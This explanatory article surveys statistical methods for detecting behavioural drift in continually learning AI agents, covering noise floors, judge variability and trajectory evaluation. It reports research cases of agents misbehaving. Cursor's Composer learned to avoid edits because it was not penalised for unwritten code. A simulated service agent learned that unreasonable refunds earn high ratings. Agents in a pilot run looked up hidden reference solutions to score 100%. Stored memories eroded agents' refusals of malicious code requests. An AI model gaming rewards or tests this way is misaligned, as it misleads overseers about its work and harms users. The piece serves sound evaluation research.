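# Measuring behavioural drift in continually learning agents with longitudinal statistics

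## What is behavioural drift in an agent that keeps learning?

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an AI agent tends to behave under the same conditions, beyond what measurement noise produces. An AI agent is a system, today usually a language model with access to tools, that writes text and also takes actions such as searching files, running programs, sending messages or issuing payments. Some agents, called continually learning agents, keep changing after release because what they encounter in their work affects what they do later. Anyone who relies on such an agent needs to know whether it still behaves as it did when somebody last tested it. The statistics for checking this come mostly from psychology and medicine, where researchers have long had to decide whether a patient has changed between two tests or has only answered a little differently.

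In the strict sense, most language models stop learning at release. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and the developer then freezes them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed models as "largely static" in this respect, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) uses the same phrase. But the text a model reads can still change a great deal. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself instead. Like Leonard's clues, an agent's notes can change what it does.

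### Three ways of learning after release

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort continual learning by the place where the new information ends up.

In-context learning happens within a single session. A language model works from a context window, the text it can take into account at once, and each message in a conversation adds to that text. If a user corrects a chatbot's arithmetic, its later answers in the same conversation take the correction into account, but a new conversation starts without it.

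Storage-based learning lasts across sessions because the system writes information to an external store and reads it back later. According to Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, Anthropic's chatbot Claude extracts details such as a user's role and preferred format after each chat and keeps them in a running summary. An agent that edits its own instruction files also uses storage-based learning.

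Parameter-based learning changes the model's weights. The nearest everyday example is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates the model in cycles of about five hours. Each cycle collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs the result through a set of tests and deploys the new version.

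Practically every chatbot and agent learns within a session. Stores are also widely used. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported in March that Claude's free users were getting memory across conversations, which ChatGPT's free users already had. Changing weights after release is still mainly a research subject, and even Composer is a borderline case. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions issued by a provider because these lack continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. Composer adapts to experience several times a day, but the company tests each update and releases it as a new version.

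The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) defines continual learning more narrowly. It counts only changes to weights, on the ground that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, counts updates to both stored information and weights. The distinction matters a lot for repair but less for measuring behaviour, because stored text alone can have large effects. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then set them tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The memories still changed the settings the models chose when calling tools. The rate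 of degraded settings was between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The researchers had refined their 105 scenarios to provoke the effect, so these rates do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

### State and behavioural profile

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all three kinds of learning in the same notation. The system has an internal state, *z*, which includes whatever it carries forward, such as earlier messages, memories, weights and settings. Given an input *x*, the system draws an answer from a probability distribution that depends on *z* and *x*. An update rule then combines the old state with the input, the answer and any feedback to produce a new *z*. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the distribution of answers to a given question stays the same, whereas in a learning system it can change over time.

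Comparing an agent's memory files or weights at two dates can show that *z* has changed, but seldom what the change means for behaviour. The state has a vast number of dimensions, most of which correspond to no particular feature of behaviour, and different systems' states have no common scale. A thousand new lines in a memory file may change an agent's behaviour less than a single line does. Psychologists face a similar difficulty, and they describe people by traits, which are relatively stable and apply across many situations, rather than by listing their genes and past experiences.

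The counterpart for an AI system is its behavioural profile, *b*, a much shorter description that covers capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). For example, an agent's ability to calculate a refund correctly is a capability, and its readiness to grant one is a propensity. Evaluators track *b* because it can be compared across dates and systems, and because it describes the behaviour users encounter. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that no such summary fully predicts behaviour, partly because answers are random and partly because particular facts and permissions also matter. A support agent whose refund limit rises from £50 to £200 will pay out more even if its propensities stay the same.

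### Testing one agent twice

A hypothetical support agent for an online shop answers complaints, can issue refunds and keeps notes on past cases. At release an evaluator tests it on 200 written complaints, and it grants a refund in 10% of them. Three months later the figure is 14%.

Each complaint in the test is an *item*. A *test occasion* is a point in time at which the evaluator gives the agent the whole test, and this example has two. Because the model's output is partly random, the agent may grant a refund for a complaint on one run and refuse it on the next. The evaluator can therefore run the same item several times on the same state of the agent, and each run is a *repeat*.

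A *copy* is a duplicate of the agent's complete state, including its notes. Testing a copy keeps the test questions out of the original's memory, and copies can also be deployed in different places. A *history* is one independent sequence of experiences. Two copies that serve different customers for three months have two histories, while one agent that serves ten thousand customers has only one.

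The agent's leniency is a *latent trait*, a disposition that the evaluator cannot observe directly and must infer from answers to several items. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal for applying psychological measurement to AI, similarly separates hallucination as an event, such as a single false statement, from the disposition to make false statements when evidence is missing.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value we would get by repeating the measurement endlessly. For a rate *p* based on *n* independent answers, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With one answer to each of 200 complaints, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points at release and 2.5 three months later. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 3.2 points, so a rise of 4 points is only about 1.2 standard errors. With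 2,000 different complaints each time, the same rise would be nearly four standard errors.

### Five explanations for the same four points

The agent may have learned to be more generous. Suppose that after weeks of angry customers it wrote itself a note that early refunds close cases faster, and it still consults that note. It now grants refunds for a larger share of the same complaints, and will continue to until somebody changes the note. This is behavioural drift through learning, and it can happen without an attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant refuses less and less over thousands of conversations.

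A score can also change when the agent has not, because its answers vary from one test to the next. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona changes in long coding sessions, contains an example. In a pilot with 5 responses per condition, the model Haiku 4.5 appeared to have drifted by 0.60 at the first step, twice the benchmark's threshold. With 25 responses, the figure fell to 0.24, which was indistinguishable from zero. Before interpreting a small rise, an evaluator has to establish the test's reliability, which determines how much a score varies when the agent stays the same.

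A change in the refund rate may come from the measurement instead of the agent. Evaluators often use a second language model, the judge, to decide which replies count as refunds. If a new version of the judge counts store credit as a refund, the rate goes up even though the agent's replies are the same. Replacing some items with more sympathetic complaints would also raise the rate without any change in the agent. A subtler problem is a failure of measurement invariance, in which the items stay the same but no longer measure the same trait once the agent has learned.

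A fourth possibility is that the supplier of the underlying model has replaced it. *Machine Psychometrics* notes that a model's behavioural profile can shift while its public name stays the same. Such a change is real and may well last, and on test scores alone it looks just like learning, but the agent's own experience did not cause it. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots twice a day. For every model, answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points on questions about presidential actions. Mistral stood out because the difference between its answers kept growing with the number of days between them, from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month. The further apart two days are,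 the more likely they are to fall on opposite sides of such a change, so a single abrupt change can look gradual.

Finally, the world may have changed. If the 10% and 14% came from the shop's live records and not from a fixed test, the cause could be a new courier that breaks more parcels, so that the agent is applying its old standard to worse cases. A fixed set of complaints rules out this explanation, at least if the test does not depend on live websites or tools. A change in the world can also cause the agent to drift. Three months of broken parcels may lead it to write a note in favour of quick refunds, and if the note remains after the shop goes back to its old courier, a fixed test would show drift.

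### Competing definitions of drift

Researchers use "drift" in at least three senses, and a result that holds under one may not hold under another. The broadest sense covers any lasting change, whatever its direction. *Machine Psychometrics* uses the word this way, calling drift "an inherent property" of deployed agents rather than an incidental defect. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) also uses it neutrally, for the difference between an agent's questionnaire profiles before and after an experience.

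In a narrower sense, behavioural drift is departure from an assigned goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions, then sent them news articles and emails that favoured profit. They measured drift as the fall in the percentage of its available budget that an agent put into goal-aligned shares, compared with a baseline run without that pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and any rise scores zero. All four models tested, which date from 2024, drifted, with scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the prompt stated it plainly. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models keep to their goal well under similar pressure, but often drift when their context includes the record of a weaker agent that drifted.

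Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero before averaging the scores over 20 paired runs. An agent that had not changed, but whose runs varied at random, would therefore get an average above zero.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines the start of drift within a task as the step from which the agent's actions no longer match any course of action faithful to the task. Both definitions assume a known goal or set of acceptable courses of action. For example, the support agent can depart from a refund policy only if the shop has given it one.

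The third sense is degradation. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, defines drift as the progressive worsening of behaviour, decisions and cooperation in systems of several agents, and proposes an Agent Stability Index to measure it. (Rath reserves the phrase "behavioral drift" for one part of this, the appearance of new and unintended strategies.) The index combines twelve measures in four weighted groups:

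| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | similarity of outputs, stability of reasoning, calibration of confidence |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | choice of tools, their order, their settings |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | agreement, efficiency of handovers, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | length of outputs, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

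Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and an agent counts as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

All of Rath's evidence is simulated. The paper projects that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% among drifting systems, based on 847 simulated workflows, and the "observation windows" of up to 18 months in its list of limitations are simulated time. The projection estimates what could happen under the model's assumptions, and no deployed agent has been shown to follow it. The index is also flawed because several of its components, such as output similarity and the order of tool calls, lower an agent's score for any change, including finding a better way of working.

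Some drift is what the developers wanted. If the support agent was turning down customers with valid claims at release, the move to 14% may be a correction. Attempts to block bad changes can also block good ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own instructions, reports that safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Composer's training loop produced both good and bad changes. Jackson and colleagues report that users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But at one point the model also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward.

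## What does a single benchmark run miss?

Composer learned to ask questions instead of editing code while it was training on live users, so a test of an earlier version could not have revealed the habit. In a snapshot evaluation, evaluators test one fixed state of a system once and assume the result still describes the system afterwards. Most AI safety testing works this way. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a government institute usually receives a model from its developer, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model or holds it back. The report stays useful until the next update because people get the same model that the institute tested.

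Pacchiardi and colleagues split this assumption into two conditions, that the system behaves the same over time and that it behaves the same for every user. A learning agent can break either one. Safeguards depend on the same assumption, because developers tune their monitoring programs on the released version of the agent. Once the agent has learned, a monitor may flag requests that the agent now handles correctly, or miss kinds of failure that did not exist at release.

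### Four ways the assumption fails

A test result can become outdated as an agent keeps learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that knows little about exploiting software flaws when it is tested, but picks up techniques over six months of working with security researchers. There is some experimental evidence of this kind of change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against agents in a simulated household, repeating the test after every 20 steps of learning. The success rate rose sharply in the early steps and stayed high for every model, although the agents' memories held only experiences from harmless tasks. Testing more often helps, unless the agent learns from the tests, since it may then learn to pass them.

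Copies of an agent also diverge when they serve different users, so a new test of one copy may reveal little about the others. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) gave four models stored facts about a user and compared the change in their reasoning with a noise floor, the apparent change when nothing about the model had changed. Reasoning shifted in all four models, by 0.75 to 0.98 standard deviations on one measure in one model. The shifts appeared mainly in the reasoning text and in less helpful answers, and the study treats them as warning signs, not evidence of harm. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) swapped memories between simulated agents with ordinary personas and an agent with an authoritarian persona. After the swap, agents on both sides scored between the ordinary and authoritarian types on a personality test. Copies may also differ in how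 fast they change.

Two measurements cannot show the shape of a change. The support agent's refund rate could have gone from 10% to 14% in a steady climb, in one jump during the second week, or by rising to 20% and coming partway back. A jump is a reason to look for an incident, while a steady climb suggests that the rate will keep rising. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from training a small language model on logic puzzles. Over ten passes through the training data, the model's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. The researchers also edited puzzles it had originally solved so that the correct answer changed. The share in which the model switched to the new answer fell from 69.5% to 28.3% over the same period. A single test at the end would have shown that the model usually failed to switch, but not that it had once switched much more often. Because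 this happened during training, it shows what repeated testing can reveal, not how agents behave after release.

The shape also depends on what evaluators measure. In *DynamicMem* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants with long memories, accuracy on one kind of task fell steadily as the history grew while performance on another did not, though both drew on the same memory. An average over tasks, or over items that change in opposite directions, would hide these differences.

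Most agent benchmarks start every task in a fresh session. For an agent that keeps notes, this deletes the history whose effect we want to measure.

### The misevolution study

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of experiments on agents that change themselves. It examines four routes to "misevolution", meaning self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results.

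| Route | How the agent changes | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A model invents coding problems and trains on solving them | Refusal of 160 requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory | A coding agent saves strategies from earlier tasks | Same 160 requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | A search program rearranges the steps in which a model is called | Same 160 requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
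| Tools | Agents write small programs and reuse them | Unsafe handling of a later task, 25 cases | not measured | 65.5% on average |

The tool experiment has no "before" figure, so it shows that agents often reuse insecure programs, but not that they became less safe. The other three routes do show a change in safety, but performance improved at the same time, so someone who tracked only capability would have recorded only the improvement. The self-trained model in the table went from 54.0% to 72.6% on a mathematics test, and the coding agent went from 46% to 60% on 50 programming tasks.

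The coding agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. It spent three rounds on 50 programming problems and saved strategies from its attempts in memory. It refused 159 of the 160 malicious requests without this memory and 87 with it. The difference is about 11 standard errors, so random variation in the answers cannot explain it. The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose less than refusals fell, from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the memory, a quarter of the requests were neither refused nor counted as successful attacks, presumably because the agent wrote incomplete or irrelevant code.

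The cause of the fall is less clear. Before the change, the agent's instructions were one sentence telling it that it was a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards they also included the memories and told the agent to learn from them. The fall could therefore be due to the content of the memories, the instruction to use them, or the amount of added text. When Shao and colleagues added a note that the memories were for reference only, refusals recovered to 66.9%, so the wording evidently matters. A control with equally long but irrelevant memories would have helped to separate these effects. The result is also based on one memory from one history, and nobody tested the agent after the first or second round, so the fall may have happened at any point in the three rounds.

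In the self-training experiment, Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps on 400 harmful requests. The share of safe answers drifted downwards, even though the training problems the models had invented contained nothing harmful. In a separate before-and-after test of a finished coding model of the same type, the safe share fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. Spread evenly over 20 intervals, that drop would be about a third of a percentage point per interval, while the standard error of a single test is about 2.3 points. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the safe share declined than that it declined gradually. The researchers also drew a smoothed curve through the results, which would make several small drops look like a gradual decline.

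The service agent was a simulated customer-service bot that stored the ratings it received. The researchers ran it for 100 rounds of conversation and tested it on 10 queries every 10 rounds. Its behaviour appeared stable until round 60, when it got much worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

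With 10 queries, a single answer moves the rate by 10 percentage points. An agent with a constant 20% rate of unsafe answers would give none in about one test in nine, and four or more in about one in eight. A gradual change could easily look sudden on such a test, and the experiment followed only one history. The explanation is plausible but comes from reading the logs afterwards. Deleting the memory of that refund from a copy of the agent and retesting the copy would have checked it directly. The ratings are also a problem, because the appendix's rater instructions for this experiment describe a customer who gives high marks only when a sales representative lies about a drone. Either the run used these instructions and rewarded dishonesty by design, or it used others and readers cannot know what the agent was rewarded for.

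In another experiment, seven models each received six handwritten memories in which bad practice had earned high satisfaction scores. In one run, GPT-5 made unsafe choices in 14 of 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39, while no model did so without the memories. These results show that a skewed record can mislead models, but not how often agents build such a record themselves. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies how such records form and reports that self-improving agents can save an unsafe but successful approach as a reusable skill.

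Two of the comparisons need care. A computer-use agent completed 39.5% of a set of unsafe tasks before self-training and 55.3% afterwards, but its success on ordinary tasks also rose, in one program from 13.0% to 40.5%. Part of the increase in unsafe completions may reflect greater capability rather than greater willingness, although the researchers also found that the agent had stopped refusing some requests. The same base model, Qwen2.5-72B, refused 36.3% of the malicious requests at the start of the workflow experiment but 46.3% at the start of a memory experiment. This ten-point gap existed before any learning, which gives an idea of how much chance and details of the set-up can affect the refusal rate.

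The experiments are good evidence that self-modification can weaken safety without an attacker. They are much weaker evidence that safety declines in two distinct patterns, gradually under self-training and abruptly under memory. The household agents showed a third pattern, with most of the damage done early.

### Working without resets

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent keeps its history between tasks. They ran each task from two existing benchmarks in a fresh session, then compared this with running the same tasks in sequences where the agent's conversation and files carried over. GAIA2, which simulates a smartphone with email, contacts and a calendar, supplied 255 tasks in sequences of 4 to 20. SWE-Bench Pro supplied 420 programming tasks from 11 software projects, in sequences of up to 40. The grading was the same in both conditions,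 so each result in a sequence can be matched to results for the same task in a fresh session. The researchers ran each phone task five times per condition and each programming task three times.

The table gives the change in the average success rate, in percentage points, when the history carried over. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Phone: searching | Phone: taking actions | Programming |
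|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −1.4 ± 4.6 | −3.0 ± 5.3 | −0.8 ± 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 ± 3.0 | −2.7 ± 4.3 | −0.2 ± 1.2 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −5.3 ± 3.8 | −6.3 ± 7.5 | −6.1 ± 2.7 |

Only DeepSeek v4 Pro clearly lost accuracy, though one of its three intervals includes zero. In fresh sessions, the three models had scored within four points of each other on programming, so the ordinary benchmark did not reveal the difference.

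Averages also hid a loss of consistency. GPT-5.4's average score on programming barely changed, but the share of problems it solved in all three runs fell from 44.5% to 36.9%, while the share it solved in only one or two runs rose. The share solved in all three runs fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set, though Froger and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this measure.

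All three models changed how they worked. They wrote 20% to 60% less output, and on programming tasks they inspected 24% to 32% fewer files. The phone agents began saving and reusing small scripts. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so later tasks that relied on it could miss people further down the list. Runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using scripts that checked whether they had everything. This comparison is observational, and the fixed-limit scripts may have been used more often on harder tasks.

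Even with a larger context window, which let them keep up to 900,000 tokens (units of text) of raw history, all three agents did worse on programming tasks than in fresh sessions. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1 points. *ContextEcho* found that summarising the earlier conversation does not reliably undo persona changes in long coding sessions.

Snapshot testing fails most clearly in the study's training experiment. Froger and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on the same tasks, one on each task alone and the other in long sessions. They scored 46.3% and 48.0% respectively on programming in fresh sessions, a difference within the margin of error. With history carried over, they scored 24.4% and 42.0%.

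Resets can also hide misconduct. In a pilot run with a configuration error, agents in continuous sessions found they could look up the reference solutions in the project's hidden history, and by the third task they were scoring 100%. This never happened in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery.

The study is limited as evidence about drift because no weights changed, a session covered at most 40 tasks, and the order of tasks was fixed. The results are mixed on whether behaviour keeps getting worse as the history grows. On the phone tasks, the change in the three larger models' success had no clear relationship to a task's position in the sequence. On the programming tasks, however, the original Muse Glimmer-30B and the version that had practised each task alone solved fewer problems as the sequence went on, and they almost stopped testing their code. The version trained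 in long sessions did not decline in this way on the same problems, so harder problems late in the sequence cannot fully explain the other two versions' decline.

### The case for evaluating trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should study trajectories, the paths that an agent's behavioural profile takes as it learns. Their goals are to map the profiles an agent can reach and how likely it is to reach each one, and to forecast how a particular deployed agent's profile will change.

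They propose doing the mapping in test environments, or sandboxes, where many copies of an agent go through long simulated histories. Evaluators can script the experiences, simulate users who react to what the agent does, or let the agent choose its next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off, measure the agent's capabilities and propensities, and switch learning back on. A sandbox for the support agent might run 50 copies through three months of simulated customers, some patient and some constantly angry, and test every copy each simulated week.

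The results could then serve as training data for a monitor. Each training example would pair the agent's state and its upcoming experiences with the profile that evaluators later measured. The monitor would learn to predict, for example, whether the refund rate will pass 20% within a month, and would give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Operators could then intervene before the rate reached 20%.

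This plan could fail for two reasons. First, an agent may be so sensitive to small differences that forecasts soon become useless, as with the weather. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference *d* grows to roughly *d* · e^(λ*t*) after time *t*, where the rate λ is positive. If differences double with every session, they grow about a thousandfold in ten sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only three or four sessions. The service agent would be an everyday example of this sensitivity if one generous rating really did change its policy.

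The other obstacle is that an agent may have several possible end states, or attractors, and which one it settles into depends on where it starts and what it experiences. For example, a note in favour of refunds could sustain itself if customers who receive refunds leave high ratings. Even if every simulated history leads to good behaviour, a rare experience could still lead elsewhere. If 50 out of 50 histories end well, the true share of bad endings could still be almost 6%, and that bound holds only for experiences like the simulated ones. An attacker can seek out experiences that the sandbox left out. One pair of diverging histories can demonstrate sensitivity, and one bad ending can reveal another attractor, but no number of good runs can rule out either.

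Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing agents to avoid these two obstacles. Developers could choose update rules that bring similar states closer together, limit how much experience an agent accumulates, or pause and reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. They accept that it may be impossible for any general-purpose learning system to avoid both obstacles, but argue that only experiments on today's systems can settle the question.

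They consider several other objections. One is that existing output filters are enough. They reply that filters can stop plainly harmful text but may miss a new tendency, or catch it too late. Another is that developers already explore possible behaviour by fine-tuning models and attacking them before release. They agree that this work has a similar aim, but point out that it doesn't account for what a particular agent experiences afterwards. A third is that evaluators could run a full set of tests after every update, as researchers do with narrow learning systems. They reply that this is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user.

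These replies are reasonable, but the paper is a position paper and reports no working sandbox or monitor. The proposed sandbox has more support, since Shao and colleagues and Froger and colleagues have already run small versions of it. For forecasting, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one model that predicts behaviour as evidence accumulates within a single context. Nobody has yet shown that a monitor trained on simulated histories can predict how an agent's behaviour will change in real use.

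### What snapshots are still good for

A single benchmark run remains the right test for a frozen system, at least until the next update. It works as a check before release, because an agent that already helps with malicious code should not be released, whatever it might learn later. It also provides the baseline for measuring later change.

Trajectory evaluation is a series of snapshots taken at intervals with learning switched off. To track the support agent, the shop would save the agent's complete state at release and every month afterwards, and run the same 200 complaints on a copy of each saved state. It would record the date, agent state and model version for every result. The number of complaints and repeats it needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect.

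## How much do an unchanged agent's scores vary?

To decide what size of change deserves attention, the shop has to measure its test's noise floor, which is how much the scores vary between runs when the agent hasn't changed. It switches learning off and runs the 200 complaints several times, each time on a fresh copy of the same saved state.

How much an unchanged agent's scores vary depends on what else varies between runs. Scores from two runs in the same hour, with the same judge and the complaints in the same order, will usually be closer than scores from two runs a month apart. Evaluators look for drift over weeks or months, so their repeat runs need to include whatever else can vary over that time.

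### Random answers, even at temperature zero

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A token's probability is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature zero the model always picks that token.

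Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0.7 this share was 0.99 for both models, so almost every answer was different. At temperature zero it was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. The measure counts any difference in wording, even when two replies make the same decision, so it overstates the noise in a metric such as refund rate.

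Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from a different token.

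The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. These calculations were slower. In a separate test, the best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

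*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such calculations, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still reports the problem in production systems in November. Fixing the seed of the random number generator does not solve it, because a seed makes the random draws repeatable but has no effect on the batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

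Agents have further sources of randomness because they work in many steps and rely on outside tools. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow or failing tools, retries and time limits among these sources. In the paper's tests, a run longer than 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer, so a slow web service could lower an agent's score.

### The order and wording of the items

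When an agent answers several items in one session, each answer becomes part of the context for the next. *CAPE* (2025) asked four models personality questions in different orders. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, while those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted considerably, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. Giving each item to a separate copy of the agent removes this effect.

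Rewording even a single item can change a model's answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) recounts an experiment in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested harmless changes to standard benchmark questions. On average over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging typo or spacing change lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. The most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively.

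Romanou and colleagues also divided the variation in each model's right and wrong answers into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for up to half of the variation. The researchers ran each version only once, so this share includes sampling noise and is therefore an upper limit on the effect of wording.

If the shop uses the same wording at release and three months later, the wording affects both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. But the shop may want to reword the complaints so that the agent cannot recognise them. It then needs to measure the noise floor with reworded complaints too, and that floor will be higher. In Nicholson's experiment, small changes of wording more than doubled the share of distinct answers at temperature zero, to 0.57 and 0.27.

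### The judge model

A judge's verdicts also vary from run to run. *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave judges the same material three times. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ten repeats of one judge left the average score uncertain by about as much as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

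Other judges are highly repeatable but biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature zero. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs. But when they compared pairs of answers, they chose one position 19 and 13 points more often than an even split, respectively, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

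In a study of change, a constant bias in the judge does less harm than a change of judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and replaced only the judge. On one set of 419 comparisons, moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised the share of correct verdicts from 46% to 62%. Taking a majority vote among repeats of the same judge hardly helped. The majority verdict from five runs of the smallest model was right 48% of the time, because the repeats mostly made the same mistakes.

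On a numerical scale, the choice of judge can affect a score more than the text does. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same texts on several qualities. On average, differences between the texts explained only 34.4% of the variation in scores, although the figure for sentiment was 74%. The rest came from some models scoring higher or lower overall, some scoring particular texts differently, and noise.

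The shop can avoid much of this trouble by keeping every reply the agent gives in a test. If the judge changes, the new judge can score the old and new replies together, in random order and with the dates removed.

### Hidden changes in the service

Suppliers also alter their models or the hardware that runs them without telling customers, and evaluators may mistake the result for learning.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the reply's possible first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the service is unchanged, so the researchers flagged a change only when the shift was large both in absolute terms and relative to that service's history. They found 37 suspected changes,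 or 0.86 per service per year. No provider confirmed any of them, though one, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses few tokens and needs only the reply text, and demonstrates it on 131 services.

A shop can run a similar check by testing the underlying model with an empty memory alongside the learning agent. If their scores move together, the supplier or the judge is a more likely cause than the agent's notes.

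### Reliability and the intraclass correlation

Test-retest reliability describes how stable scores are when the same people or systems take the same test more than once. It runs from 0, where the differences between scores are all error, to 1, where the scores repeat perfectly. Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual benchmark for established questionnaires given to people. The Big Five Inventory-2, a personality test, reaches 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks.

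For language models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends repeating the whole test in independent sessions. This may take 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or evaluators can continue until the average score is as precise as they need. They should also make sure that no software between them and the model returns stored replies, because that would make the noise look like zero.

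A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w)

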